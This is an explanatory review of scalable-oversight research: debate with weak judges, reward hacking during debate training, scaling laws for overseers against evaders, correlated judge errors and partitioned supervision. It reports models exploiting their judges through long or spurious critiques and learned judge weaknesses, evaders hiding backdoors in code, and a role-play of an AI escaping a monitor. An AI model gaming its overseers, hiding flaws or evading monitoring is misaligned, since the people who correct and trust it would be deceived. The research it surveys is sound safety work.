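When a proof can't settle whether work is correct, raters will have to rely on critiques, debates and other help from AI. Most experiments with such help involved only a small difference in capability between the model and its checker. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the people who questioned GPT-3.5 were almost as accurate as the model. Wider gaps are hard to test with people, because someone still has to know the right answers. Researchers therefore widen the gap by giving the person's job to a weaker AI model.

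### A weak model in the person's place

Using weak models in place of human raters makes much larger experiments possible. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of help on nine tasks, using about five million model calls. The substitution assumes that whatever helps a weak model check a strong one would also help a person check a model equally far ahead of them. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. A small model may fail to follow an argument that most adults could follow, while a larger one may share blind spots with the model it checks, since both learned from similar text.

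Carro and colleagues tested the assumption by showing weaker models the same debates that had made people more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no way of combining the models' verdicts helped significantly. These models were weaker than the debaters but already knew far more about the topics than the people did, so they had less to gain from a debate and were poor stand-ins for non-specialists.

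### When debate helps a weak judge

In the 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues had copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debate each other. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultants were wrong half the time, so the harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers alone:

| Task | Effect of debate on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
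| Three reading tasks, with the text hidden from the judge | Helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest |
| Five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | Helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and hurt Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| One task with images | Made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge tested |

On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text itself. As with human judges, debate mainly made up for missing information.

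The researchers also examined cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway, which is closer to ordinary use. When judges heard only that model, they were about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. When they also heard an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

Newer models have done better on tasks where nothing is hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the solution. The gains below are on a 0–100 scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

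| Strong model and judge | Share of problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

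Debate helped even across the widest gap, where the judge could solve only a fifth as many puzzles as the model it judged. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The false-approval rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in these pairings, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. Five pairings can suggest a pattern but are too few to establish it. The critics' claims were also unusually easy to check. For instance, a critic can name an input that makes a program fail.

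Training is a harder test, because the stronger model can learn its judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training the model to act as a critic too maintained the judge's performance for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when correct answers were rewarded directly. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but another round of debate compensated for this.

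The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques were so long that the judge sided with it on almost every problem, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The gap in ability between critic and judge was also narrow, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

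### Rating overseers and evaders

None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games in which an overseer has to stop or catch an evader. They gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as evader, using the same chess formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. The formula gives an overseer rated 400 points below the evader a 1 in 11 chance of winning, and an overseer rated 800 points below about a 1% chance.

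The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used to measure general ability, and fitted lines to the results.

| Game | What greater general ability does | Estimated success across a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia: villagers identify a hidden killer | Helps overseers more than evaders | 13.5% |
| Debate: a judge picks the right side | Helps judges, but hardly changes debaters' ratings | 51.7% |
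| Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw | Helps evaders much more than overseers | 10.0% |
| Wargames: a monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps overseers, but hardly changes evaders' ratings | 9.4% |

The result for Wargames is close to one in 11 only by coincidence. A 400-point gap in general ability need not mean a 400-point gap in a particular game. If every 100 points of general ability add 50 points of skill at both roles, the gap in the game is 200 points. If overseeing is also easier, by enough to rate an overseer 200 points above an equally capable evader, that advantage cancels the gap and the overseer wins half the time.

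The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this, and the table applies it to a 400-point general gap, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both roles:

| Overseer's lead over an equally capable evader | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
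|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Splitting the gap into smaller steps therefore helps only if overseers already have an advantage over equally capable evaders. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a model that evaded one check might help the next model evade its own.

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other estimates, but a judge would win half of all debates by tossing a coin. In Backdoor Code, stronger evaders won more often mainly because they were better at writing a hidden flaw that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working flaw from a stronger model than one from a weaker model. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that checkers missed more of the accidental mistakes in stronger models' answers. Engels' team had instructed the evaders to hide a flaw, and many of the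 resulting flaws were obvious to people.

### Do strong models make the same mistakes?

If no person can check a strong model, developers may ask another strong model to do it. This works less well if both make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer, then subtracted the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right.

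Across 130 models from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

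Differences between models can also make imperfect supervision more useful. Goel and colleagues trained small models for a task, then trained larger models on the small models' answers. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%, and they improved most where teacher and student had differed most. So a model trained on flawed answers can become more accurate than its teacher, though these students were still small and started out less accurate than their teachers.

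Newer models show the same trend towards shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller models that were right 66% of the time. If two judges with 92% accuracy erred independently, one would have an 8% chance of being wrong when the other was. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance is about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). By the paper's formula, the three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

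Mistakes in the answer key could make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because three judges who all chose the better answer would seem to share an error when the key is wrong. Randomly changing up to 10% of the key barely affected the correlation among weaker judges, but a faulty key matters more for judges who rarely make mistakes.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in the newer test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as Google's models did with one another. Smaller models shared few errors with the leading models, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models roughly doubled the independent evidence. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with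 93.3% for a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Human specialists may be able to help even when none of them can solve a problem. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the problem is not heart disease. In their method, each possible answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the correct answer lies in their field. If it doesn't, they have ruled out one option.

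Suppose a question has K options and the model avoids the ruled-out option a share q of the time. Then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, a third of its wrong answers, or 10% of all its answers, will match the ruled-out option. It therefore avoids that option 90% of the time. The formula then gives its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%, without anyone having to know the right answers.

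To reach the same precision, the method needs about 3.9 times as many judgements as an ordinary answer key for this model, and 71 times as many for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues used it to estimate a model's accuracy at sorting medical abstracts by disease as 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the method gave an extremely imprecise estimate of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways to combine calls to a model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests, although the researchers tried two versions of the signal and reported the better one.

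The researchers generated the specialists' verdicts from known answers instead of asking real specialists, so the verdicts were always right. The formula magnifies any mistakes in them. If 2% of the ruled-out options were correct, the estimate for the model that is right 70% of the time would fall to 66% with four options and to 50% with 16. The method also assumes that problems are hard because they span many fields. But if a model finds a heart condition that no cardiologist would recognise, a cardiologist will wrongly rule it out. The formula also estimates only average accuracy, so a rater still doesn't know whether to accept a particular answer.

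### Beyond the measured gaps

The models that Engels' team tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377. The widest gap between them was 274 points, so all four estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines. The researchers assumed the lines stay straight, although under their own theory, skill at a game eventually levels off. They ran most of the tests between February and April 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

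The scale itself may also understate large gaps in ability. Chatbot Arena's ratings come from people choosing between answers. If people can't tell which answer is better, a much stronger model will receive only a slightly higher rating. A scale based on tasks with known answers would avoid this problem.

Researchers could test the lines directly by having the 2025 overseers play against 2026 evaders and checking whether the overseers win as often as predicted. No one appears to have published such a test. The more recent debate experiments are encouraging, but they measure how much adding a critic helps at particular gaps in strength between model and checker. Oversight could still become less reliable overall as the gap widens.

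There is little practical experience with methods such as debate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. Researchers also haven't measured how the benefit to human checkers changes as the gap in ability between model and checker grows, even over a small range. Each human experiment covers only one or two gaps and uses its own questions and time limits, so the results can't be put on a common scale.
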